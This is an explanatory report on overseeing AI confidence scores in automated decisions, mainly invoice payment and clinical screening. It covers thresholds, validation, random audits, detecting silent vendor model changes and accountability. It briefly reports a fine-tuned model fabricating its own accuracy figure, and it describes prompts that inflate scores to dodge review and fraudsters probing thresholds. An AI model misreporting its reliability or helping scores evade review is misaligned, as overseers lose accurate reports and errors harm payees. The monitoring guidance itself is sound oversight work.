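| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Even the best combination broke the rule in about one case in eight. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B worked much better. The training examples showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The model then made the right choice in 98% to 100% of cases, including on film ratings, which were not in the training data.

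Without the hint, the model's score fell to about 84% overall, and to between 48% and 68% when an error cost four times as much as a review. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure. The training had therefore taught it to apply the cost rule, not to judge its own reliability. A company that already has a trustworthy accuracy figure can make the same comparison in one line of ordinary code, where an auditor can read the threshold and nobody can change it by accident.

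The study covered only yes-or-no tasks with fixed, known costs, and its models are not the leading ones of late 2026. Newer models may choose better, but a company would have to repeat the test to find out, and again whenever it changed models.

### When too many answers share one score

A company can set its own threshold only if the scores differ enough to give it a choice. In *Beveridge*, Jothi (2026) compared two new Beveridge decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and five general language models on 10,238 answers. Jothi sorted each system's answers by confidence and found the largest share a company could accept with 95% of the accepted answers correct.

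| System | Accuracy on all answers | Share accepted at 90% accuracy | Share accepted at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beveridge-Large-C | 87.0% | 93% | 76% |
| Beveridge-Pro-C | 86.0% | 90% | 69% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 82.2% | 71% | 0% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 81.4% | 74% | 0% |
| Jev | 81.1% | 77% | 59% |
| Mistral Large 4, Mistral Large 3 and Nemotron 3 Super | 68.7% to 78.1% | 0% | 0% |

The general models gave the same top score to between 23% and 67% of their answers, and a threshold has to accept or reject all of those together. Fewer than 95% of the answers in each of these groups were right, so no threshold could meet the 95% target for these models. Gemma 4 was more accurate overall than Jev, but a company with that target could have used Jev for 59% of its decisions and Gemma for none.

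Jothi developed the Beveridge models and tested them against competitors. More than half of the answers came from a benchmark Jothi also built, and the general models ran with reasoning turned off or low and with a single prompt format. A different scale or prompt might have spread out the general models' scores. But the basic problem is real. Chatrath and colleagues also saw it in an unrelated test, where Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values across 750 clinical cases, and the only way to meet their target was to review every case.

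Good overall results can also hide useless answers to one question. Beveridge-Large-C was always right about whether an invoice exceeded a limit, but it was right only 27% of the time about how late an invoice was paid. Always giving the most common answer to the lateness question would have been right 35% of the time.

### Approving the process as a whole

READY, the procedure that Chatrath and colleagues developed at Scale AI, tests the AI and its reviewers together. An organization first decides what counts as success and how reliable the combined process must be. It then runs the AI on cases with known answers and calculates the reliability and cost of each possible review policy, such as reviewing every case below a given threshold. It chooses the cheapest policy that meets the target and, without changing it, tests it on cases not used to choose it. The process passes only if the lower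 95% confidence limit of its reliability reaches the target.

Reliability combines the two routes a case can take:

reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted cases + share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers

The clinical audit used 375 cases to choose thresholds and another 375 to test them, with a reliability target of 76%. Sonnet 5's threshold sent 29.6% of the test cases to review, and 83.7% of the verdicts it accepted were right. If reviewers are right 90% of the time, reliability is 0.704 × 0.837 + 0.296 × 0.90, or 85.6%. The lower limit was 82.6%, above the target, so the process passed. GPT-5.4 was almost equally accurate alone, but it needed 39.2% of its cases reviewed and its reliability was lower, at 82.8%.

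Buyers should compare systems at several targets, because a comparison at a single target can mislead. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate without review, and Qwen's confidence scores ranked its answers better. But at one target, Qwen needed 61.9% of its cases reviewed and MiniMax only 33.9%, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points.

The separate test matters because the threshold that seems to need the least review on one sample has usually benefited from luck. When the researchers chose thresholds that only just met the target on the first half of the cases, 46% of the policies passed on the second half. When they aimed 5 points higher, 95% passed. GLM-5.2 failed even with this margin. It needed review for only 10.9% of cases and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but the lower limit of that estimate was 72.5%.

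No clinician reviewed any cases for this study, so the 90% figure for reviewers is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it. Lowering it to 80% raised the share of cases needing review, averaged over a range of targets, from 53% to 76%. When reviewers get worse, a fixed reliability target requires more reviews to achieve the same result, whereas the cost rule calls for fewer because a weaker review is worthwhile less often.

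Chatrath and colleagues also report that Sonnet 5's process would pass if reviewers were right 68% of the time, while GPT-5.4's would need them to be right 81% of the time. An organization should measure its own reviewers on escalated cases, which are probably harder than average. If the invoice company wants 99% of all its payments to be right, pays 70% of invoices without review, and finds that 2% of the invoices its clerks check are still wrong afterward, then 99.4% of the unreviewed payments would have to be right.

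If a company later changes only its target or its estimate of review costs, it can calculate a new threshold from the saved results without running the AI on the old cases again. It can then test that threshold on new cases.

### Does the score have to be calibrated?

According to Chatrath and colleagues, a score has to rank cases well but does not have to be calibrated. This is true for the way they use scores. READY sets a threshold by checking how many accepted cases turned out to be right, so the threshold's numerical value does not matter in itself. The invoice company could do the same. It would pay exactly the same 3,000 invoices with a threshold of 0.97 on its uncorrected scores as with a threshold of 0.95 on the corrected ones.

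*UCCI* seems to support the opposite view, because it credits recalibration with most of the benefit of its router, which cut costs by 31%. Isotonic regression reduced the router's ECE from 0.12 to 0.03, and other routing methods cost 5% to 11% more at the same F1 score.

Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores, so any threshold on the corrected score selects the same queries as some threshold on the raw score. The researcher could have found that raw threshold with the same labelled data. Recalibration made the score easier to interpret, but it cannot have improved the ranking that produced the saving.

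The 31% saving is also overstated. *UCCI* counts only the large model's cost for each escalated query, although the small model has to process the query first to produce the score. The reported costs imply that about 53% of queries were escalated. Counting the cost of both models for those queries reduces the saving to about 13%.

A company needs calibrated scores when it uses them as probabilities. The cost rule is the simplest example, since 0.95 is the right threshold only if a score of 0.95 means a 95% chance of being right. Calibration also matters when errors differ in cost. Suppose the company loses the full value of any invoice that is misread. A $200 invoice with a 90% chance of being read correctly has an expected loss of $20, while a $20,000 invoice with a 99% chance has an expected loss of $200. A clerk with time to check only one should check the larger invoice, even though it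 has the higher score.

A single threshold for printed and handwritten invoices also works only if the same score corresponds to the same error rate for both. Calibrated scores help even a company that sets its thresholds from outcomes, because it can later compare the errors it expected with those it finds.

### From silent running to staged release

Past cases can't show everything that will happen when a process goes live, so the invoice company can learn more by first running the system silently for a few weeks. The AI reads and scores every invoice, and the software records which ones it would have paid, while clerks still process them all without seeing the AI's results. The company saves nothing during this period, but the AI's mistakes can't affect payments. It may find practical problems as well as errors, such as a type of attachment missing from its test sample.

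Silent running works here because the AI finishes its reading before anyone decides whether to review it. Chatrath and colleagues point out that when a person can step in partway through a task, doing so changes what the agent does next. In such cases, an organization has to test the actual policy in operation or in a simulation. Silent running also cannot show whether suppliers or staff become less careful once reviews stop, as mortgage lenders did when they began selling their loans.

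The company can limit that risk by releasing the system in stages. It might start with small invoices from long-standing suppliers, pay a random 150 a day without prior review, and have clerks check each one afterwards. It should decide in advance which results would justify expanding the system and which would require stopping it.

For example, the company breaks even at an error rate of 5%. If clerks check 1,000 payments and find no more than 38 errors, the company can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, provided the errors are independent. At 150 payments a day, the check takes seven working days. A process with a true error rate of 3% would pass about 94% of the time. The company could then include larger invoices or newer suppliers, and repeat the test for each group it adds.

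### The Swedish mammography trial

A randomized trial provides stronger evidence because it compares two complete processes, including how people respond to them, under the same conditions. The largest such trial of AI in cancer screening assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, as is standard in Europe. In the AI group, a risk score helped determine whether one or two radiologists read each scan.

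In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, the AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that each level contained about a tenth of the scans. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious areas. The system flagged the riskiest 1% of scans, and radiologists were instructed to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

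The score measured the risk of cancer, not the AI's confidence in its own answer, and its levels were ranks instead of probabilities. Earlier studies of past scans supported setting the cut-off at 10, because that level contained 87% to 90% of the cancers that screening had detected.

The trial's researchers also planned a safety check after 80,000 women had joined, and set a minimum of 3 detected cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group. The AI group had 6.1 and the control group 5.1, so the trial continued. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the results for all participants. Radiologists detected 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group. The AI group required 44% fewer readings and had no significant increase in false alarms.

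The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. Detection alone could not show whether the reduced reading was safe, because it did not count the cancers that radiologists missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in return for the lower workload. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the AI process narrowly met that standard.

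Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. The difference in interval cancers was not significant. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%, but the trial did not establish that reduction.

The trial is strong evidence that a score can safely direct human attention. But at least one radiologist still read every scan, so the trial did not test anything like paying an invoice that nobody has read. It also cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the marks on the images, because the AI group had both. The trial used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists in one country.

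Recruitment began in April 2021 and the final results appeared in January 2026. A company using a language model would probably have replaced it several times in that period. An invoice trial could be much faster because clerks can check a payment immediately, while the cancer trial had to wait two years for missed cancers to appear. The company could randomly assign invoices to the automated process or to full review, then have different clerks check the final payments from both groups.

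Suppose full review leaves 1% of payments wrong and the company would accept 1.5%. If the two processes were equally accurate, a trial would need about 4,900 checked payments in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that the automated process met this standard. At three minutes each, the checks for both groups would take about 490 hours. Assigning whole suppliers to the groups instead of single invoices would also show whether suppliers become less careful, but it would take a larger sample because errors tend to cluster by supplier.

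## How can an organization find errors in cases that nobody reviews?

An organization can find errors in unreviewed cases by having people check a random sample of them. Confidence scores, complaints and clerks' corrections can all look normal even as the software makes more errors with high confidence. If 1% of unreviewed cases are normally wrong, the organization needs to check about 800 to notice a rise to 2%. It should also decide in advance what it will do if the sample reveals a problem.

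### What the reviewed cases leave out

Suppose clerks at the invoice company find that the AI misread 900 of the 3,000 low-scoring invoices they check each day. The AI was right on 70% of those, but the company has no record of how the AI did on the 7,000 invoices it paid without review. The AI's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 21%, if it misread all 7,000, to 91%, if it read them all correctly. The true figure in this example is 84%, but clerks can't narrow the range by checking the low-scoring invoices more carefully. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* derives this range for any partly reviewed set of outputs.

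Past results alone can't show whether the decisions being automated now are correct. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) studies software that approves payments, blocks them or sends them to a fraud analyst. Deng proves that, without an assumption about how fast error rates can change, today's records are equally consistent with every payment the software is now approving being sound and with every one being fraudulent. The company therefore has to keep auditing for as long as it automates and decide how long to trust an old audit.

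### Random audits and how to weight them

In a random audit, software selects a sample of paid invoices, and a clerk checks each one against the original document. Every paid invoice has to have a chance of being selected, and the company has to know what that chance is. Clerks who pick invoices that look odd may find more errors, but they can't estimate how many remain.

Cases don't all need the same chance of being audited. In Deng's data on card payments, fraud's share of the automatically approved money was about three times its share of the automatically approved transactions, so a count of errors would have understated the harm. The invoice company could audit 2% of its small invoices and 20% of its large ones, then weight each result by the number of invoices it represents.

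| Invoice amount | Paid a day | Audited | Errors found | Invoices each audit represents | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $5,000 | 6,500 | 130 | 12 | 50 | 600 |
| $5,000 or more | 500 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Total | 7,000 | 230 | 32 | | 700 |

The clerks found errors in 14% of the invoices they audited, but the weighted estimate is 700 of 7,000 invoices, or 10%. Without the weights, the company would overstate its error rate because the lottery oversampled the group with more errors.

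A company can also divide its audits among bands of confidence scores, even if the scores are badly calibrated. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions, with 200 labels per audit. When every band got the same number of labels, the estimate of overall accuracy was typically off by 4.6 percentage points. When each band got labels in proportion to its size, the error was 2.5 points, slightly better than the 2.8 points expected from a plain random sample. Equal allocation did worse because most answers had similar scores, and the bands containing them got too few labels.

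Auditors should compare errors by supplier and document type as well as by score. Dey and colleagues simulated two groups whose errors canceled out at every score. A test that used only the scores missed the errors, but one that also used the cases' features found them.

A small audit can find no errors even when the error rate is substantial. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) reports a check of data that an AI extracted from clinical trial documents. Reviewers looked at the 40 items with the lowest confidence and a random 24 of the rest, and found all 24 correct. The study estimated that the data were about as accurate as fully manual work, but finding no errors in 24 items is compatible with an error rate of almost 12%. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) audited 1,000 of 19,405 records and weighted the results to represent the whole collection.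 The audit led the researchers to cut the AI's count of regulated data uses by more than half.

Using a second AI as the auditor saves less labor than it seems to, because people still have to measure how often that AI is wrong. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, this approach needed fewer human labels than a random audit for only 6 of 56 pairs of models on text questions, and for none on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, yet using it as the auditor would have taken about four times as many human labels as a random audit. An auditor that accepts nearly every answer is usually right about an accurate model, but it misses the errors an audit is meant to find.

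### How long it takes to notice a rise

Suppose the company has corrected its scores, and only 1% of the 7,000 invoices it pays each day are now wrong. It wants to know if the rate reaches 2%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The standard formula for the number of audits is

n = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀))²

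where p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one. The answer is about 790, or roughly 800. At the old rate, 800 audits would find 8 errors on average, and at the new rate 16. If the company sets its alarm at 13, the exact chance of a false alarm is about 6% and the chance of catching the rise is 81%.

The delay depends on how many invoices the company audits each day. The table assumes three minutes per audit.

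| Share of paid invoices audited | Audits a day | Clerk hours a day | Working days to reach 800 | Extra wrong payments by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 35 | 1.75 | 23 | 1,610 |
| 1% | 70 | 3.5 | 12 | 840 |
| 2% | 140 | 7 | 6 | 420 |
| 5% | 350 | 17.5 | 3 | 210 |
| 10% | 700 | 35 | 2 | 140 |

At $4 an audit, auditing 2% of cases instead of 1% costs another $280 a day. Each time the error rate doubles, the extra audits prevent 420 wrong payments, which saves $33,600 at $80 each. They pay for themselves if the error rate doubles more than once every 120 working days. Going from 2% to 5% would pay for itself only if the rate doubled more than once every 20 days.

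These delays assume that all 800 audits come after the change. If the company tests fixed batches and the error rate rises halfway through one, that batch will contain older, better results and may not trigger the alarm. Smaller companies also wait longer, because they need the same 800 audits. A company that pays 700 invoices a day and audits 2% of them would need 58 days.

A daily check catches large jumps much sooner. With 140 audits a day and an error rate of 1%, an organization would find six or more errors by chance about once in 300 days. If the error rate jumped to 10%, it would find that many on more than 99% of days.

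Audits also take up reviewer time that automation is supposed to save. Deng used past online payments and simulated audits to test a rule that allows automation only where recent audits support it. Analysts had to review 27% of all payments at an audit rate of 5%, 23% at a rate of 10%, and 38% at a rate of 30%. With too few audits, the software wasn't allowed to act, and with too many, the audits themselves became a large share of the work. Slow audit results also limit automation. On the card payments, the evidence supported automation 25% of the time when results arrived immediately, but only 3% when they took seven hours.

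### Why the second reviewer should not see the score

Audits can miss errors too, because people who see an AI's answer tend to overlook its mistakes. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested 2,784 people on a task much like checking invoices. Participants saw tables from company reports and judged whether the figures an AI had supposedly extracted from them were correct. They caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of those that broke a rule about which figures count. People who liked AI missed more errors than skeptics did. Participants also flagged fewer figures when they had to type in the correct value.

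The participants in that experiment saw no confidence scores. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an AI's confidence and asked them to judge whether its answer was right. In the group with an overconfident AI, people accepted 62% of the wrong answers in the first ten trials and 19% in the last ten of 50. They improved because they learned the correct answer after every trial, feedback that a clerk checking invoices rarely gets. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's own confidence moved towards the AI's, which made some overconfident participants worse at judging their own accuracy.

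Reviewers who see the AI's answers can also make the AI look more accurate than it is. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* by Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), 410 people labeled the themes of recorded conversations, some with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions didn't make them faster but changed their labels, and the model scored significantly higher against those labels than against independent ones. The task was subjective, so the effect may be smaller for a factual item such as an invoice total. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) found a similar problem with medical images. Seeing the AI's output seemed to improve readers' accuracy by 4.9 points when measured against the original labels, but by only 1.5 points against an independent standard, which covered 27 of the 50 images.

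People don't always defer to AI. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that dermatologists mostly kept to their own diagnoses. They switched only 10% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, and kept their correct diagnosis 86% of the time when the AI was wrong. This may be because of their medical training or because they had already made their own diagnosis. Experience alone doesn't seem to prevent deference. In one experiment described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% when a simulated AI suggested the wrong category.

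The safest procedure is therefore to make auditors record their own answer first. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) does this in a study of clinical AI, where reviewers don't know which system they are judging and can't open an AI-drafted correction until they have locked in their own labels. At the invoice company, an auditor would see only the original document and type in the five critical fields, and software would compare them with the AI's reading. Typing takes longer than clicking "correct", but it takes equally long whether the AI was right or wrong, so the auditor saves no time by letting an error pass. The company should also mix audited invoices into the clerks' normal queue, because a clerk who knows an invoice scored above 0.9 may check it less carefully.

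Clerks who handle low-scoring invoices also need some protection. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two best candidate answers raised their accuracy by 17 points when the model was right, but made no significant difference when it was wrong.

### Signals between audits

Most companies already collect other data that could warn them of a problem sooner or more cheaply than an audit. Each kind misses something.

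| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of scores | The AI is scoring differently, or the invoices have changed | More errors at the same scores |
| Coverage | More invoices are skipping review | Riskier invoices replacing safer ones while the total stays the same |
| Overrides by clerks | More errors among low-scoring invoices | Every error above the threshold |
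| Complaints and reversed payments | Errors that hurt a supplier | Overpayments that suppliers keep or don't notice |
| Delayed outcomes, such as suppliers' annual statements | Errors that everyone overlooked at first | Anything recent |
| Fixed test invoices, rerun daily | A change in the AI system | A change in the invoices |

Some combinations of signals are more informative than any one signal. For example, if coverage rises while overrides fall, the company should audit the invoices that have started to pass the threshold, because the AI's confidence scores may have risen without any improvement in accuracy.

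Fixed test invoices work best when the company compares the results invoice by invoice. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of test cases whose outcome differs between two versions of a system. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 test invoices move from review to payment and another 30 move the other way. Coverage stays the same, but this measure is 6%, and the company knows which 60 invoices to look at. The company still has to check the amounts the AI reads, because the measure doesn't count an invoice that both versions pay, even if the new version misreads $4,310 as $4,810.

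*PRISM* (2026), a system for testing customer-service chatbots, reruns its whole test suite every day to catch changes within 24 hours. When a test fails, it drafts a new prompt for an operator to approve. The invoice company would have to validate the score again before adopting a prompt like this.

If a prompt is run only once a day, ordinary randomness can look like a change. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, suggest running the same prompt many times and recording how often each outcome occurs. One way to measure the distance between two days is to add up the absolute differences in each outcome's share and halve the total. If an invoice passes the threshold in 90 of 100 runs one day and 70 of 100 the next, the distance is 0.2. The method needs only the model's responses, so it works on commercial models,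 but it doesn't show whether a change is an improvement.

### When the vendor changes the model

A vendor can change a model's behavior without changing the model's name. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 model services from ten providers hourly for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, nearly all in open-weight models hosted by other companies, and none in OpenAI's 19 services. The providers they contacted either didn't reply or wouldn't give details, so the changes remain unconfirmed.

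One test sends the model the single letter "x" and asks for one token and its probabilities. It repeats this and checks whether the average probabilities have changed. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year for a model priced like GPT-4.1, compared with $332 for rerunning a small set of exam questions. But only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned token probabilities.

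*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the text of the response. It uses prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost tied in probability. To find them, the company sends each candidate prompt three times, with the model's randomness set as low as possible, and keeps those that produce more than one response. Even a tiny change in the model can break such a tie, so the company reruns these prompts later and checks whether the mix of responses has changed. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones that rely on text alone.

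Vendors sometimes fail to notice changes in their own systems. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's systems degraded Claude's responses and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues). Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and its *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that any infrastructure change needs checking on all of them. The company admitted that its own evaluations missed the problem (quoted in Willison, 2025). In 2026, users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for six weeks before the company explained the cause. Three changes to the product were responsible, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), and neither the model's weights nor the API had changed. A company that buys a finished invoice product is exposed to changes in both the infrastructure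 and the product.

Requesting a fixed version of a model helps, but it doesn't guarantee fixed behavior. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a Claude model's answers had drifted even though Anthropic had promised in its documentation that the version would not change. One component of the measured bias had halved while another stayed exactly the same, so a single summary figure could have hidden the drift. The evidence in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) is weaker. Code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day, and code from the same model failed one test the next day. The researchers took this as a sign of an unannounced change, but with so few runs, the difference could also have been chance.

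These checks show only that something has changed. When one detects a change, the company should rerun its labeled test invoices and validate the score again.

### Pressure to automate more

Some of the danger comes from inside the company. Suppose a manager earns a bonus if coverage reaches 80%. The manager could lower the threshold, but a colleague might notice. A less obvious way is to add a line to the prompt telling the AI not to be too cautious, so that invoices it used to score 0.88 now get 0.92. The dashboard would show a record level of automation, but if 250 of the extra 1,000 invoices automated each day were wrong, the company would save $4,000 a day in reviews and lose $20,000 in errors.

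Even a well-meaning team that tries 20 prompts and keeps the one with the highest coverage will tend to choose the one that inflates scores most. Direct evidence of staff gaming confidence thresholds seems to be lacking, but the mortgage lenders who relaxed their checks once they could sell the loans are a close precedent.

Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, propose a control for fraud systems. The organization records how costly it considers each kind of error relative to the others, and people outside the team that owns the model's accuracy figures approve the ratio. It logs changes to the ratio separately from changes to the model, so that nobody can pass off a new policy as a routine update. The invoice company should do the same for its threshold and prompt. It could also base the manager's bonus on total cost, including the errors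 that audits find, and have the audit team report to someone other than the manager. Bonuses for reviewers are less promising. Beck and colleagues offered the most accurate 10% of participants an extra £0.75, which made no consistent difference.

Fraudsters may also try to manipulate the score. Aldridge and Krawciw point out that a criminal can send many variations of a transaction and learn which ones get through. A fraudulent supplier could do this with invoices by watching how quickly the company pays each one. Random audits make this harder, because no wording or layout can guarantee that an invoice will avoid review.

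Retraining can make errors permanent. Suppose the AI reads the subtotal on a supplier's new layout as the total, with a score of 0.97, and the company pays it. If the company later treats all paid invoices as correct examples, the AI learns to repeat the mistake. A recalibration layer fitted to those records would treat scores of 0.9 or more as always right, even though 700 of the 7,000 paid invoices in the original example were wrong. Beck and colleagues similarly warn that errors people accept can carry over into the next generation of models.

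The company should record how it knows that each reading is correct, and train the model only on readings that a person has verified. Clerks correct only invoices below the confidence threshold, so the company also needs the weighted audit results. It should keep some audited invoices out of training to test the new version on them.

### Rules for stopping and reopening

The people who must respond to an alarm may also benefit from automation, so the company should agree on rules for responding beforehand. These rules would suit the company with a 1% error rate and 140 audits a day.

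| Trigger | Response | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 13 or more errors in a batch of 800 audits | Raise the threshold to a stricter level that the company has already tested, and double the audits | Risk manager, the same day |
| Six or more errors in one day's audits | Stop automatic payments | Any audit supervisor, at once |
| A test shows that the AI has changed | Send invoices that would not have passed before to clerks until tests are complete | Risk manager |
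| Fewer than 800 audits in ten working days | Stop automatic payments | The software |

The first rule will produce two or three false alarms a year, which is acceptable because each leads only to some extra reviews. But raising the threshold may not help if the AI has started giving inflated scores. If a new sample above the higher threshold also fails, the company should stop automatic payments.

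The last rule reflects Deng's argument that evidence goes out of date. Deng takes the upper confidence limit of the audited error rate and adds an allowance for how much the rate could have changed since the audits. Suppose the company accepts an error rate of up to 2%, its audits give an upper confidence limit of 1.5%, and it allows for a rise of 0.05 percentage points a day. If the audits are six days old on average, the total is 1.8% and automation can continue. After ten more days without audits, the total is 2.3% and automation has to stop. The allowance is a policy choice, and setting it too low is dangerous. When risk was rising in Deng's simulations, a rule with no allowance approved unsafe automation almost every time in the worst case, compared with 4% of the time with the correct allowance.

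Stopping automation would leave clerks with another 7,000 invoices a day to check, which would take about 44 more clerks, so the company should plan to pay the most urgent invoices first and hold the rest until their due dates. Average workloads are a poor guide to how many people it needs on call. On Deng's card data, analysts reviewed 46% of payments on average, but in at least one period in 20 they had to review all of them. Restarting should be harder than stopping, and the process should first have to pass the same test it passed before its first use, this time on new invoices.

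The company then has to deal with the payments it has already made. If the error rate doubled six days before the alarm, the company paid 42,000 invoices in that time, of which about 840 were wrong. Checking all 42,000 would take 2,100 hours. Under the cost rule, an invoice is worth checking only if it has more than a 5% chance of being wrong or the amount at stake is unusually large.

To find those invoices, the company can have a different model read all 42,000 again and send the disagreements to clerks. The clerks should also review every large payment and every invoice from suppliers whose errors triggered the alarm. They can then check a random sample of the rest to estimate how many errors remain. If the sample contains too many, the company should widen the search. It should also check earlier invoices, because the problem may have begun before the alarm sounded.

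All of this requires good records. For each payment, the company needs to keep the original document, the AI's reading, the score, the threshold, and the versions of the model and prompt. Otherwise, it can't tell which payments a faulty version approved.

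## Who is accountable when a confident automated decision is wrong?

The organization that uses an AI system is usually accountable for the system's mistakes, even if a vendor supplied the model and no employee looked at the case. One named person in the organization should accept the expected errors before automation starts, and an independent validator should be able to refuse approval. EU law can also treat a score as a decision in itself if others almost always act on it. A confidence score is most likely to meet that test when it directly harms someone, for example by blocking an account until an employee reviews it.

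### Who decides what

Banks usually divide responsibility for a model among three "lines of defense". *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) describes them as the model's developers, validators independent of the developers, and internal auditors who check the validators. The invoice company could divide the work in much the same way.

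| Role | Who might fill it | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Business owner | Head of accounts payable | The number of wrong payments and what they cost |
| Builders | Software team | Running only the model, prompt and threshold that the company approved |
| Validator | Risk analyst whose pay does not depend on coverage | The quality of the tests, with the power to refuse approval |
| Internal audit | Auditors who report to the board | Checking that everyone else did what their records claim |
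| Board | Directors | The total loss the company will tolerate, and which payments always need a person |

The head of accounts payable should propose the threshold, because that department both gains from automation and bears the cost of errors. The proposal should give the consequences in money, because a manager who signs a form with "threshold: 0.95" on it may not realize how much the errors will cost. Under the cheapest policy in the earlier example, which sets a threshold of 0.95 on the corrected score, errors cost $7,200 a day, or $1.8 million over 250 working days.

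If the validator agrees with the figures and the expected loss is within the board's limit, the finance director can approve the threshold. Lowering it later should require both people's approval again. Raising it or stopping payments should require only one person's approval, since a mistake in that direction usually leads to extra review and some late payments.

One person should sign off on the confidence threshold and be accountable for it, even if a committee discusses it. American Banker asks whether a bank could name the individual accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes without making a phone call first. That individual also needs the authority to stop the system, or they will be blamed for errors they had no power to stop.

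Independence matters during testing as well as at approval. Flanagan, Das and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Methodology for Assessing the Risk of Metric Failure in LLMs* that experts who grade an AI's outputs may score them too generously, knowingly or not, to speed up approval. They suggest hiding from graders which system they are grading, rotating the graders and auditing their results for bias. The team, most of whom worked at the bank BNY, rated this risk as medium in probability and high in impact, based on their own experience rather than a measured rate.

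A company with three people in its finance department can't fill five roles, but it could pay an outside accountant to validate the system and have its owner approve the threshold. Someone who earns a bonus from automation should not also certify the error rate.

### What the records should hold

The company needs one record of each approval and another of each payment. The approval record should identify the versions of the model, prompt and correction tested; the sample; the errors found; the people who signed; any objections; and an expiry date. Ahmadi Achachlouei proposes tying every approval to specific versions of the evidence and storing a digital fingerprint of each document, which changes if anyone edits the document. An approval for one model version then can't carry over to the next unnoticed.

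The payment record shows how the company applied that approval to one invoice. Here are two invented examples.

| Field | Paid without review | Sent to a clerk |
|---|---|---|
| AI's reading of the total | $4,310 | $960 |
| Raw score | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Corrected score | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Threshold for the corrected score | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Model, prompt and correction versions | 7, 12, 3 | 7, 12, 3 |
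| Approval in force | No. 14 | No. 14 |
| Reviewer | Nobody | R. Patel |
| Time spent on review | None | 2 min 40 s |
| Change made | None | Total corrected to $690 |

The software should record the reviewer as "nobody" when no one reviewed an invoice, because a blank could also mean that it lost the clerk's name. It should also record how long each review took. A clerk who approves hundreds of invoices at two seconds each is not reviewing them, and the company should find that out before it comes up in a legal dispute with a supplier.

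Flanagan and colleagues consider poor documentation both likely and damaging, particularly missing version histories and unclear ownership of the measures used to judge a model. They propose a central register with a named person responsible for each measure. The invoice company could use such a register to record what counts as an error, so that a new manager cannot improve the error rate by changing the definition.

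### Can an AI do part of the validator's work?

An AI could probably help a validator read documents, suggest tests and look for contradictions, but there is still no good evidence that it adds much. Ahmadi Achachlouei argues that an AI agent must never have the authority to approve a model or skip a required test. That fits SR 26-2, which describes effective challenge as the work of individuals.

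A company that replaces a manual process with an AI agent and automatic tests could easily give the agent too much credit, because the tests may find most of the faults while the agent only repeats their findings. Ahmadi Achachlouei therefore proposes building the automatic tests first, without a language model, then adding one agent task and crediting the agent only with the faults it finds that the tests missed.

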